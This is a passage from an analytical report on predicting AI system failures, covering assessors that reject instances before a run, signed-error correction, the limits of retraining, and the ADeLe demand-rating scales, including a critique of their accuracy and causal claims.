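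Franc and colleagues give the general result. If *λ* is the highest average loss that the owner will tolerate, the policy that accepts the most instances has a cut-off of

*γ* = *λ* + *b*

for the expected loss on a single instance, where *b* is never negative. In the example, *λ* is 5% and *b* is 35%, so the cut-off is a 40% chance of error. There is room for only four of the 20 instances at the cut-off, so the policy chooses among them at random.

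If every accepted instance has at most a 5% chance of error, the expected error rate among them is also at most 5%. But this guarantee depends on correct probabilities for individual instances, which are harder to check than the average error rate over thousands of accepted cases.

PredictaBoard's shares are based on average accuracy, so the 22% of questions on which GPT-4o was 90% accurate could include some on which it had little better than an even chance of being right. If an error costs 100 and a refusal costs 5, an owner should not accept the whole group, because errors would cost an average of 10 per question.

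### Newer models and longer tasks

Choosing which inputs to refuse may be harder with models that reason before they answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a simple predictor that used only the words in each mathematical problem. For GPT-OSS-20B, the predictor's AUROC was 0.68 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.58 at the highest. The AUROC of a predictor that used only the problem's length fell from 0.62 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. These figures are far below the 0.916 for GPT-3, but both the models and the tasks differ, and a more capable assessor might predict better from the same text.

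GPT-OSS-20B succeeds on 92% of the problems at its highest setting, so using it for all of them would cost 8 per problem at the costs above. An owner could still gain by refusing some problems, but a predictor that barely ranks the problems by likelihood of success may not find a large group with success rates above 95%.

An agent's forecast before a run can be at least as useful as a review afterwards. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review of the finished work, even though the review had more information. The differences were not always statistically significant. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

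All the agents were overconfident. Some predicted they would succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Suppose an error carries a loss of 10 and referring a task to a person carries a loss of 5. Accepting a task is then better than referring it only if the chance of success is above 50%. An owner who believed the 77% forecast would accept the tasks and lose an average of 7.8 per task, compared with 5 from referring every task.

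An owner could also start the run and stop it if the agent seems to be failing. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* found some support for this in code generation. An estimate that combined the evidence so far predicted success better as the junior model wrote more, but the signal from a single moment was unreliable for part of the run.

Failure is harder to predict early in longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested agents on three benchmarks of difficult research questions and found that their uncertainty partway through was of limited use for predicting failure. An agent that seemed uncertain halfway could change its search and succeed, while a confident one could still fail.

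Some owners let the model decide when to refer a task to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models behave as if they had very different thresholds for doing this, and that their size and design did not predict those thresholds. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two Qwen3.5 models by 25 points. Replacing a model with a larger one from the same family could therefore change how many cases reach a person, even if the owner's costs stay the same.

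An owner can avoid this by asking only for a probability and applying the threshold in ordinary software. The probability still needs calibrating, and it may be too coarse. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) found many ties among the confidence values that language models stated. If a model states 95% for half of all tickets, any threshold will accept or refuse all of them together.

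## Predicting the size of an error and correcting it

Refusing an instance leaves the work for someone else. If an assessor could predict that an estimate will be 2 too low, the owner could run the system and add 2 to its answer. Lolaev and colleagues build an assessor for this purpose. It predicts the system's signed error, meaning the size and direction of the error, instead of its chance of success.

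### From a predicted error to a corrected output

The error is

*e* = *y* − *ŷ*

where *y* is the correct value and *ŷ* is the system's output, so a positive error means that the output is too low. The assessor learns from past errors and gives a forecast *ê* for each new instance. Once the system has run, the corrected output is

*ŷ* + *f*(*ê*)

The function *f* equals *ê* if the size of *ê* is at most a cut-off *ε*, and 0 otherwise. This guards against bad forecasts by removing implausibly large corrections.

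To judge whether the system will succeed, Lolaev and colleagues choose a largest tolerated error, *e*<sub>max</sub>, and define relative success as

1 − |*ê*| / *e*<sub>max</sub>

or 0 if |*ê*| is greater than *e*<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose the system's output is 10, the predicted error is +2 and the largest tolerated error is 8. The corrected value is 12, and relative success is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. For strong systems, the paper usually sets the cut-off at a quarter of the largest tolerated error, which is 2 here, so this correction is just small enough to apply. If the predicted error were +3, the output would stay at 10 and relative success would be 0.625. With this cut-off, the assessor corrects only the outputs it rates at 0.75 or higher, and an owner might prefer to send the rest to a person.

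Lolaev and colleagues acknowledge that relative success is not a probability, so a value of 0.75 does not mean that three in four such outputs will be acceptable. Relative success also describes the output before correction. The assessor does not estimate how far the corrected value of 12 may still be from the truth.

For classifiers, the error is a list with one number for each class. If a classifier gives a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse", the errors are −0.5, +0.6 and −0.1. If an assessor predicted errors of −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1, adding them to the probabilities would give 0.3, 0.7 and 0, which would change the answer from "cat" to "dog".

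### Large gains for weak systems

Lolaev and colleagues tested correction on the same small networks and 29 datasets used to test selection. The table shows the mean absolute error on the nine datasets where the systems predicted a quantity. The last column, calculated for this report, is the cut-off for the best system divided by that system's error before correction.

| Dataset | Best system | Corrected | Weakest system | Corrected | Cut-off / best system's error |
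|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (age of a shellfish) | 1.594 | 1.561 | 2.861 | 1.536 | 0.31 |
| School marks, mathematics | 1.738 | 1.724 | 4.203 | 2.434 | 0.29 |
| School marks, Portuguese | 0.8819 | 0.8822 | 3.025 | 1.507 | 0.57 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 6.319 | 6.230 | 12.050 | 4.516 | 0.40 |
| Superconductor temperature | 10.122 | 9.990 | 18.587 | 10.754 | 0.37 |
| House prices | 2.353 | 2.534 | 9.703 | 2.432 | 1.27 |
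| Bike (number of shared bikes) | 0.164 | 0.349 | 11.968 | 3.872 | 15.2 |
| Comments on posts | 6.990 | 7.234 | 11.067 | 5.771 | 0.89 |
| Energy from wave farms | 0.0971 | 0.0966 | 0.1855 | 0.0769 | 0.26 |

The weakest systems improved on all nine datasets, and on Abalone the error fell from 2.86 to 1.54. For the best systems, the error fell on five datasets and rose on four. Most of these changes were small, but on Bike the error more than doubled, from 0.164 to 0.349.

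The cut-off probably explains the Bike result. Lolaev and colleagues set the largest tolerated error at 10, which allowed corrections of up to 2.5 to a system that was typically wrong by 0.164. Across the nine datasets, the best system improved wherever the cut-off was at most 0.40 times its average error, and got worse wherever the cut-off was at least 0.57 times that error. This could be a coincidence, and the systems the assessor selected show no such pattern. Still, an owner would be wise to base the cut-off on the system's past errors.

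Classification results look better. The best system's balanced accuracy rose on five of the ten two-class datasets and fell on one. Its accuracy rose on eight of the ten datasets with more than two classes and fell on one, by only 0.01 points. The weakest systems improved on 19 of the 20 datasets.

These figures are too favourable, because Lolaev and colleagues tried five cut-offs on each classification dataset and reported the best result. If corrections had no real value and each of the five results was independently as likely to be a gain as a loss, at least one would show a gain 97% of the time. The five results share an assessor and are far from independent, so the bias is smaller than this suggests. Choosing the best cut-off cannot explain the largest gains, such as a rise from 57% to 87% for the weakest system on a dataset of car ratings, but it could explain many of the gains of less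 than a percentage point.

The cut-off matters a good deal. In another test, using support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) on a dataset of spam emails, Lolaev and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.45. The selected systems' accuracy rose from 82.4% to 90.0%, while the best system's fell from 93.5% to 92.7%.

### Who is doing the work?

If a system always outputs 0, its error equals the correct value, so an assessor that predicts the error well has learned the task itself. Something similar may have happened in these experiments. The assessors were larger than the networks they corrected, and Lolaev and colleagues applied no cut-off to the weakest systems on the nine datasets in the table. On a dataset about maternal health, the best network was right 53.2% of the time and the weakest 39.4%, but after correction both were right 61.1% of the time.

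A fair test would compare the corrected systems with a network of the assessor's size trained directly on the task, but Lolaev and colleagues report no such comparison. The largest gains are for the less accurate systems, which they say it is natural to drop in practice.

### When to leave a system alone

A correction learned from limited data contains errors of its own, and for a strong system these can outweigh the errors it removes. Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, works out where the balance lies for a system that a user can query but not retrain. Let *δ* be the system's typical error and *n* the number of marked examples. In the worst case, the lowest squared error that any method can achieve is, apart from constant factors and a small cost for checking the correction,

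min{ *δ*², *n*<sup>−2*β*/(2*β* + *d*)</sup> }

The first term is the system's error without correction, and the second is the error that remains after learning a correction. Here, *d* is the number of input features, and *β* measures how smoothly the ideal correction varies between similar inputs.

With 1,000 examples, one feature and *β* = 1, the second term is 0.01, so correction is worthwhile if the system's typical error is above about 0.1. With ten features, the second term is about 0.32 and the threshold rises to about 0.56. These figures ignore the constants, but they show how quickly a correction becomes harder to learn as the number of features grows.

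Zhou also simulated corrections learned from 20 examples. When the original system was perfect, always applying the correction raised the squared error from 0 to 0.0335. Using the correction only if it helped on a few held-out examples reduced that error to 0.0027. When the original system was very poor, correction cut the squared error from 2.25 to 0.15.

*JockeyBench* (2026), a benchmark of race predictions, tests AI agents that can revise their own forecasting programs. The two best agents, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol, never changed their first program. Each day brought only 24 to 36 results, too few to tell a real weakness from chance. The small model Qwen3.5-9B used 13 programs per run and lost accuracy by fitting each day's noise.

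Error correction can still improve a strong system if its errors have a clear pattern. *Deep Residual Error and Bag-of-Tricks Learning for Gravitational Wave Surrogate Modeling* (2022) describes a second network that learned the errors of a first one. The second network barely improved the predicted amplitude of gravitational waves but cut the squared error of the predicted phase by a factor of about five.

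### Anticipation, boosting and stacking

The assessor predicts the error before the system runs, so the owner can use the prediction to reject the instance in advance. But the owner can only use it to correct the output after the run, so correction shares the drawbacks of any other check made at that stage.

Making the forecast early also limits which errors it can correct. If the right value is 12 and a system estimates 10 on one run and 14 on the next, the assessor cannot predict whether to add 2 or subtract 2.

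The arithmetic of the correction is much older than assessors. Friedman (1999), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, describes gradient boosting, which builds a model in small steps. When the aim is to reduce squared error, each step fits a small model *h* to the current errors, *y* − *F*(*x*), and updates the prediction to

*F*(*x*) + *ρh*(*x*)

where *ρ* sets the size of the step. Without the cut-off, an assessor's correction is one such step with *ρ* = 1. But boosting produces a single model, and each step learns from the same training examples as the last. Lolaev and colleagues' assessor corrects finished systems, learns mainly from their errors on examples held out of their training, and uses a profile of each system so that it can serve several at once.

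Stacking also learns from held-out examples. In *Stacked Generalization* (1992), Wolpert proposed training a second model on the predictions that other models make for examples they were not trained on. Stacking is usually used to combine several models, but Wolpert also describes using it with a single model to estimate that model's error and then correct it.

In stacking, the second model usually receives the first model's prediction as an input, so it can learn to correct a negative house price. An assessor cannot do this because it makes its forecast before the first model has predicted a price. An owner who intends to run the system on every instance gains nothing by withholding the output from the corrector, and should use stacking or a similar method.

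### Why not retrain the system?

It can be argued that if an assessor can predict a system's errors, the system itself needs fixing. Suppose an assessor predicts that a system will undervalue old houses by €20,000. The system could be trained on the same records as the assessor to value old houses properly. The owner would then have one model to maintain instead of two, and no assessor errors to guard against. If the system's errors follow no pattern, the assessor cannot correct them either.

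Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, formalize this for systems that give a probability *p* for a yes-or-no outcome. Such a probability implies an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). They prove that a second model can predict the squared error better than this formula only if the system's probabilities are miscalibrated within some group of instances that the second model can identify.

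Suppose a system gives every self-employed loan applicant a 20% chance of defaulting, but half of them default. If the 20% were correct, the mean squared error would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It is actually 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. A second model that predicts an error of 0.34 for these applicants reveals the fault, and the owner can correct it by raising the 20% to 50%. The error then falls to 0.25, which is what the corrected probability implies, so the second model can no longer improve on the system's own estimate of its error.

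Gollakota and colleagues found in experiments that the second model's advantage was larger when the system was more miscalibrated within groups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to classifiers that decline uncertain cases, and relates how far their choice of which cases to decline falls short of perfect to how well they can predict their own mistakes.

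However, the theorem compares the second model with a probability that is available only after the system has run. The assessor in *Reject Before You Run* ranked instances slightly worse than GPT-3's own confidence did, so it gave no evidence that GPT-3 needed fixing. It was useful because it could reject instances before anyone paid to run GPT-3 on them, which retraining GPT-3 would not have made possible. The theorem also applies only to systems that estimate their own error, and many do not.

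#### Systems that users cannot retrain

A customer who rents a model usually can't retrain it. Zhou tested this situation with CLIP, a pretrained image model, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With 2,000 labelled images, a correction raised CLIP's accuracy from 59.4% to 66.7%, while a new model trained only on those images reached 57.2%. But when the original system is poor, correcting it can be less accurate than training a new model. In a simulation with 20 input features and 100 examples, a poor system had a squared error of about 1.0 after correction, compared with 0.49 for a new model.

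Even owners with full access to a system may hesitate to retrain it. They may lack the computing power, time or original training data (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016, *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*), and rebuilding the system can create new errors (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018, *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*).

The 2016 paper proposes a small add-on that detects past mistakes from the system's internal numbers. If those numbers are spread evenly through a 50-dimensional ball, a simple linear rule can separate one random point from a billion others with a probability of about 99.6%. An engineer can therefore patch one recorded mistake with little risk to the other answers, although this does not show that the patch will catch the next mistake.

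*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) describes an add-on meant to catch new mistakes by approving or rejecting a classifier's answers. Suppose the add-on's threshold rejects 90% of the known errors for one class. With 100 known errors, the paper's formula guarantees that the add-on will reject at least 73% of new ones, and with 500, at least 82%. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and the add-on may also reject many correct answers.

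#### Auditors and extra information

The need for an independent auditor is a good reason to keep the two models separate, but it answers the objection only temporarily, because an auditor who finds a predictable fault can report it and the owner can then retrain the system. Until then, the assessor can keep the affected instances away from the system.

Records from many systems are a weaker argument for predicting signed errors than they seem, because calculating a signed error requires the correct value, and an owner who has those values could train the system on them directly. Pooled records are more useful when they only mark outputs as right or wrong, or when a new system has too few results to show where it fails. Lolaev and colleagues' experiments cannot establish whether pooled records add anything beyond direct training, since their networks all learned from the same data.

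The assessor has a firmer advantage if it uses information that the system never receives. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a model that screens X-rays using data from several hospitals. One hospital may lack the computing power to retrain the model but have each patient's medical history. A small second model could use that history to predict errors that retraining on X-rays alone would not remove.

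#### Errors that remain

Retraining cannot remove errors that come from chance or imperfect measurement, but an assessor may still be able to predict how large they will be. Suppose a system makes the best possible estimate of every sale price, but ordinary flats sell for €2,000 above or below the estimate and unusual houses for €20,000 above or below. A buyer would want to know how large an error to expect.

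An assessor trained on signed errors would give both groups a relative success of 1, because positive and negative errors cancel out. An assessor trained on absolute errors, with a largest tolerated error of €25,000, would give the flats a relative success of 0.92 and the unusual houses 0.20. Assessors trained on signed errors underestimated the size of errors for every type of system that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested.

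The signed errors that Lolaev and colleagues use are therefore most useful for finding faults that retraining could often fix. An owner who can retrain the model should use them to find and fix those faults, and then train an assessor on the absolute errors that remain.

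## Explaining where and why a system will fail

A forecast of a 20% chance of success is a good reason to refuse an instance, but the owner cannot learn from it how to prevent the same failure next time. To repair the system, change the task or warn users, the owner needs to know what the failures have in common, and preferably what causes them.

### What counts as an explanation

The word "explanation" can mean several things. One is a justification of a single output after the system has produced it. For example, software can highlight the parts of an X-ray that most affected a diagnosis, or a language model can write out reasons for its answer. Such justifications come too late to help anyone decide whether to run the system, and the study by Steyvers and co-authors suggests they may not help much in checking the output either.

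Another kind of explanation describes the inputs on which failures are concentrated, such as "handwritten receipts with more than 20 lines". Anyone who recognises such a receipt can act on the description before running the receipt-reading system. But the description does not explain why the system fails on those receipts.

The most ambitious explanation names, in advance, an ability that the system lacks. For example, a system may fail to read long handwritten receipts because it loses its place after about 20 lines. If so, it should also fail on long printed receipts, which nobody has tested yet, and succeed on a long handwritten receipt cut into three pieces. A description of the kinds of input on which the system fails does not predict how it will perform on other kinds.

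A forecast can be accurate without explaining why a system fails. Suppose a chain of shops runs the reader on 1,000 receipts, 100 of them from branch 7. The reader gets 90 of those 100 wrong, and 45 of the other 900. An assessor that uses only the branch number has an AUROC of about 0.83, but the errors at branch 7 happen because its printer is low on ink. When the manager changes the cartridge, the assessor will keep rejecting receipts that the reader can now handle, and when the ink runs low at branch 12, it will accept receipts that the reader can't. An assessor that measured how dark the print was would still work after both changes, and the owner could also use it to find out what to fix.

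### Describing where failures gather

*Towards Accountable AI* (2018) is an early example of failure analysis. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz studied a photo-captioning system in which one component detected objects, another composed possible captions, and a third chose the best. They combined people's judgements with data from the components to describe the conditions in which the system malfunctioned, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

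Some of these conditions concerned the content of the photograph, and others concerned what happened inside the system. Only the content is known before a run, but the internal conditions are more useful to an engineer deciding which component to repair.

A search for regions where a system often fails also turns up false ones. Suppose a system misreads 10% of receipts, with no pattern to the errors, and an engineer looks at groups of 20 receipts. Each group has a 4.3% chance of containing at least five errors (an error rate of 25% or more). If the engineer tries 200 descriptions, about nine will pick out a group with that many errors by chance. The remedy is to check every description on fresh receipts before anyone relies on it.

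In *Towards explainable evaluation*, Drapal, Prudêncio and Silva Filho (2024) started from an assessor instead of a list of failures. According to Zhou and colleagues' supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they extracted readable rules from trained assessors to identify regions where a system's performance is predictable. For the receipt reader, such a rule might be "if the receipt is handwritten and has more than 20 lines, expect failure".

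Such a rule makes the assessor's forecasts easier to understand, and a person can use it without running the assessor. However, it describes the assessor rather than the system. If the shop chain's assessor relies on branch numbers, an accurate rule will be "if the receipt comes from branch 7, expect failure", and readers won't learn about the ink from it.

Language models can now write the descriptions. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree, where each branch has a written description of an ability and contains the questions that test it. The model's results on those questions show which branches it does badly on, and these form a list of its weaknesses. In tests on two benchmarks, the method identified weaknesses more precisely than rival methods did. Training data chosen to address those weaknesses also improved the model more than data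 chosen in other ways. The training result is more convincing, because a description that fitted past failures only by luck would be a poor guide to choosing training data.

Even an accurate description can mislead someone who applies it to the wrong cases, as apparently happened in the teaching experiment by Stringham and colleagues.

### Ability and difficulty

Psychologists who design exams have long had a way to separate what a person can do from how hard a question is. In item response theory, each test-taker has an ability *θ* and each question has a difficulty *b*, both on the same scale. The two-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer as

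*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *a*, called the discrimination, sets how sharply the probability changes when ability and difficulty are close. Suppose a system has an ability of 1 and a question has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. The exponent is −1.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5, and *e*<sup>1.5</sup> is about 4.48, so the system has a 1 / 5.48, or 18%, chance of answering correctly. If its ability rose to 2, the chance would be 50%.

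Testers estimate all of these numbers from a table of results, with one row for each test-taker and one column for each question. Nobody has attempted a new question, so testers have no values of *a* and *b* for it, and an assessor that needs those values can't make a forecast. The estimates also depend on who took the test. Zhou and colleagues point out that human populations are fairly stable, but a new generation of AI models can change every estimate.

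One solution is to work out a question's difficulty from its content. In the linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, experts list each question's demands, and the difficulty is a weighted sum of those demands. Testers can then forecast results on a question that nobody has attempted. But the model still gives each test-taker only one ability, so it can't represent a system that is good at chemistry and bad at logic.

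### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", in *General Scales*. The method replaces a single ability and a single difficulty with 18 of each. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric, a written guide to rating how much of something a question requires, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text, and modelling what other people think. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or on the internet, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating, unguessability,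 is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Volume is on the list because a question can be hard without requiring a high level of any ability. Suppose a system gets 95% of simple additions right. If an exercise has ten additions and all ten must be right, the system will pass about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the system is bad at arithmetic.

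The researchers applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. That required 289,944 ratings, too many for people to make, so the language model GPT-4o made them. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. On an index of agreement where 0.7 is usually considered good, GPT-4o's agreement with the group averaged 0.86. DeepSeek-V3, a model from a different developer, reached 0.83.

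The meaning of a level is less certain. Zhou and colleagues intend each level to be ten times as demanding as the one below. At level 3, a random group of 1,000 people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who gets the question right, so only about three people in 1,000 would. Yet they suggest that the Sally-Anne test, which most five-year-olds pass, may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. It is therefore safer to read the levels as consistent ratings of how demanding questions are than as estimates of how many people could answer them.

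#### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure one of a system's abilities, the researchers select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They calculate the system's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a falling curve to the results. The ability is essentially the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions qualified. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, so it should get about half of such questions right at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Its average score on these questions was 62%. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 question would lower the average to below 40%, but it would not change the model's ability or its success rate at each level. The measurement also uses no results from other systems, so a new model cannot change an old one's profile.

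The scale is weaker at the top, because the battery contains few questions at level 5. To complete the curve, the researchers assume that every system's success rate falls to zero by level 20. Several systems have estimated abilities above 5, and those estimates depend heavily on this assumption. The 15 systems in the study, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, are also much less capable than today's leading models. Zhou and colleagues plan a second set of rubrics to cover levels 5 to 10.

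The profiles show that knowledge depends mostly on the size of the model. Models that reason at length before they answer are better at logic, quantities, and picking out relevant information. They also seem better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions test this.

Demand levels can also explain why a model appears able to reason on one set of problems but not on another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, solves 61.8% of the easy problems in OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, but only 13.3% of the hard ones. On the ADeLe scales, the easy problems mostly demand level 3 reasoning, and more of the hard ones demand level 4. Zhou and colleagues explain the steep drop by placing the model's reasoning ability near these levels. The hard problems are also slightly longer and more unusual, so reasoning demands may not account for the whole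 difference.

### Predicting success on familiar tasks

The researchers used the ratings to train an assessor for each of the 15 systems. Each assessor is a random forest that takes a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability as inputs. The researchers split the questions into ten parts and forecast the results on each part after training on the other nine, so the assessors were tested on new questions from tasks they had seen in training.

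The preprint compares these assessors with two others that worked from the text of the question: a random forest that used averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the preprint's averages over the 15 systems, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Assessor's input | AUROC | Average gap between forecast and observed success rate | Training time per system |
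|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 1.1 points | 4 seconds |
| Word vectors | 0.805 | 3.2 points | 160 seconds |
| Question text, fine-tuned model | 0.840 | 4.3 points | 300 hours |

In the *Nature* version, the first AUROC is 0.838. The demand-based assessor therefore ranks questions as well as the fine-tuned model, and its probabilities are better calibrated. It trains in four seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model takes 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand-based assessor's AUROC is lower on tasks and benchmarks withheld from training.

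The four seconds don't include the time GPT-4o takes to rate each new question on 18 rubrics, which it has to do before the assessor can make a forecast. Rating a question may cost more than letting a small system attempt it, and an owner who only wants to avoid wasted runs of a cheap model would then gain nothing. The ratings make more sense when a run is expensive, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when the owner has many systems, since one set of ratings works for all of them.

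The 63 tasks also differ widely in difficulty, which probably raises the AUROC, as with the BIG-bench and GPT-3 results.

#### Around 90% accuracy

Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting whether models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will solve a new task. Researcher Fernando Martínez-Plumed gives a higher figure, "around 90% accuracy", in AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a press release for the paper from the Universitat Politècnica de València.

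These figures appear to be mislabeled AUROCs. In the preprint, the AUROC on familiar tasks is 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B. AUROC measures only how well the assessor ranks questions, so it can differ considerably from accuracy, which is the share of questions for which the assessor correctly predicts success or failure.

The supplement contains enough information to estimate the accuracy. A chart shows how many of the 16,108 forecasts for GPT-4o fell into each tenth of the probability scale. For example, 5,615 were above 90% and 469 were below 10%. The forecasts are well calibrated, so GPT-4o should have succeeded in about 95% of the first group and failed in about 95% of the second. If every forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the same calculation over all ten groups gives an accuracy of about 83% for GPT-4o and about 81% for Llama-3.1-405B.

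GPT-4o succeeded 71% of the time and Llama 68%, so always predicting success would have been right that often. The assessors are a real improvement on this, but they would be wrong about one question in six for GPT-4o and nearly one in five for Llama, not one in ten. These estimates are also for familiar tasks, whereas the publicity is about new ones.

### Whether the explanations are causal

In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues claim more than accurate prediction. They write that their method allows "*causal* explanation and prediction for both instances and systems". Their example is a system with four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and an instance with four demands, at levels (0, 4, 1, 0).

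| | Ability | Demand | Margin | Chance of success if only this mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

The last column applies the item response formula to each margin, with a discrimination of 1. The system has more than enough of three abilities but is two levels short on the second, so the researchers predict failure and name the second ability as the reason. Raising that ability from 2 to 4, or lowering the demand for it from 4 to 2, would bring the margin to zero and the chance in that row to 50%. Raising the third ability should make no difference.

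The example assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. This is plausible for some tasks, since good grammar won't help a system that doesn't know any chemistry. But when the researchers built a predictor that compares abilities with demands directly, the version that ranked questions best mostly averaged over the 18 abilities. If a question has four options and a system is two levels above every demand, this formula gives the system an 83% chance of success. If one ability is instead two levels below its demand, the estimate drops only to 76%, whereas the example's reasoning implies a drop to about 12%.

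The best forecasts came from random forests, which learn directly from the question ratings and each system's results and never use the ability profile. Microsoft presents the 88% figure as the result of comparing a model's profile with a task's demands, but that comparison had an average AUROC of only 0.757, with large calibration errors. The accurate predictor and the readable explanation are two different models, which share only the question ratings.

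#### What else predicts failure

If systems fail because they lack particular abilities, a predictor that ignores those abilities should do much worse than one that includes them. Zhou and colleagues tested several reduced versions of their predictor on familiar tasks.

| Information used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 |
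| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 |
| All 19 ratings, in a simple weighted sum | 0.801 |
| Abilities minus demands, in a formula | 0.757 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 |
| GPT-4o's single rating of how difficult the question is | 0.729 |

A single rating of difficulty gives about two-thirds of the full set's improvement over guessing. Atypicality, volume and unguessability together do slightly better, even though none of them measures reasoning or subject knowledge. Removing those three from the full set barely reduces the improvement. Questions that are demanding in one way tend to be demanding in others, so the remaining ratings carry much of the same information.

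The full set of scales still predicts clearly better than one overall rating, so the separate scales do contain extra information. But when several demands rise together, it's hard to tell which caused a failure. A question that demands level 5 logic may also be long, unusual and difficult to understand. If a system fails on it because of its length, the profile may still point to logic.

Such explanations can also be circular. ADeLe calculates a system's ability in logic from its record on questions that demand logic, so saying that the system failed one of those questions because its logic is weak may only restate that it usually fails such questions. The explanation is more informative when it leads to a correct prediction about a different kind of question, which ADeLe makes possible by using the same scales for every task.

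Individual failures can be hard to explain. In one example from the supplement, GPT-4o failed to identify the post that the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after he was foreign minister. Both the human raters and GPT-4o rated the question's highest demand at only level 3. Zhou and colleagues call such failures surprising and suggest that several moderate demands may have combined. But the passage supplied with the question gives no dates for Kallas's time as a minister, so it lacks the information needed to answer, which may be a simpler explanation.

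The ratings also can't account for failures that depend on wording. If GPT-4o answers one version of a question correctly and a slightly reworded version incorrectly, both versions will usually have the same demand levels and therefore the same forecast.

A causal claim needs an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Suppose a system fails on a set of chemistry questions, and its profile suggests it lacks the relevant knowledge. Researchers could add the missing facts to half of the questions and irrelevant facts of the same length to the other half. If the profile is right, the system should improve only on the first half. Researchers could test other abilities in the same way, for example by splitting a long exercise into short ones to reduce its volume.

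The studies of existing benchmarks do not isolate one difference between questions at a time. Zhou and colleagues themselves show why this matters in their discussion of RIMO, a mathematics benchmark with two versions. A model gives a number in one version and writes a proof in the other. Models do worse on the proofs, and the benchmark's creators blamed weak mathematical reasoning. But the proofs also demand more comprehension and expression, and they are marked differently. The same objection applies to any explanation based on comparing sets of questions that differ in several ways, including some of ADeLe's.

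On current evidence, ADeLe can show which task demands usually accompany failure, giving an engineer a reasonable list of causes to test. It does not establish which of them caused a particular failure.

### Matching ability profiles to jobs

Companies can use such explanations to decide which tasks to give AI, a decision they usually have to make without test results for their own work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapted ADeLe for this purpose in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*.

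The researchers started with their own list of 18 abilities used in everyday work, such as planning, working memory and understanding emotions. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash independently rated 19,535 benchmark questions on how much of each ability they demand. The two models' ratings differed so much for two abilities, one of them attention, that the researchers dropped both. The ratings for many of the remaining 16 rose and fell together across the questions, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight. They then estimated the abilities of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI.

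All six had similarly shaped profiles, with strengths in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weaknesses in planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly because it was much better at planning.

To find out what jobs require, the team surveyed employees and kept the 410 responses that passed quality checks. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, then the five abilities that mattered most for each activity, and divided 100 points among those abilities. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability scores, weighted by these points. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and 4.90 for integrating information, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.37 and 5.06. If an activity relied only on these two abilities, and equally on each, Gemini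 3.1 Pro would have a suitability of 4.58 and Gemini 3 Flash 3.72.

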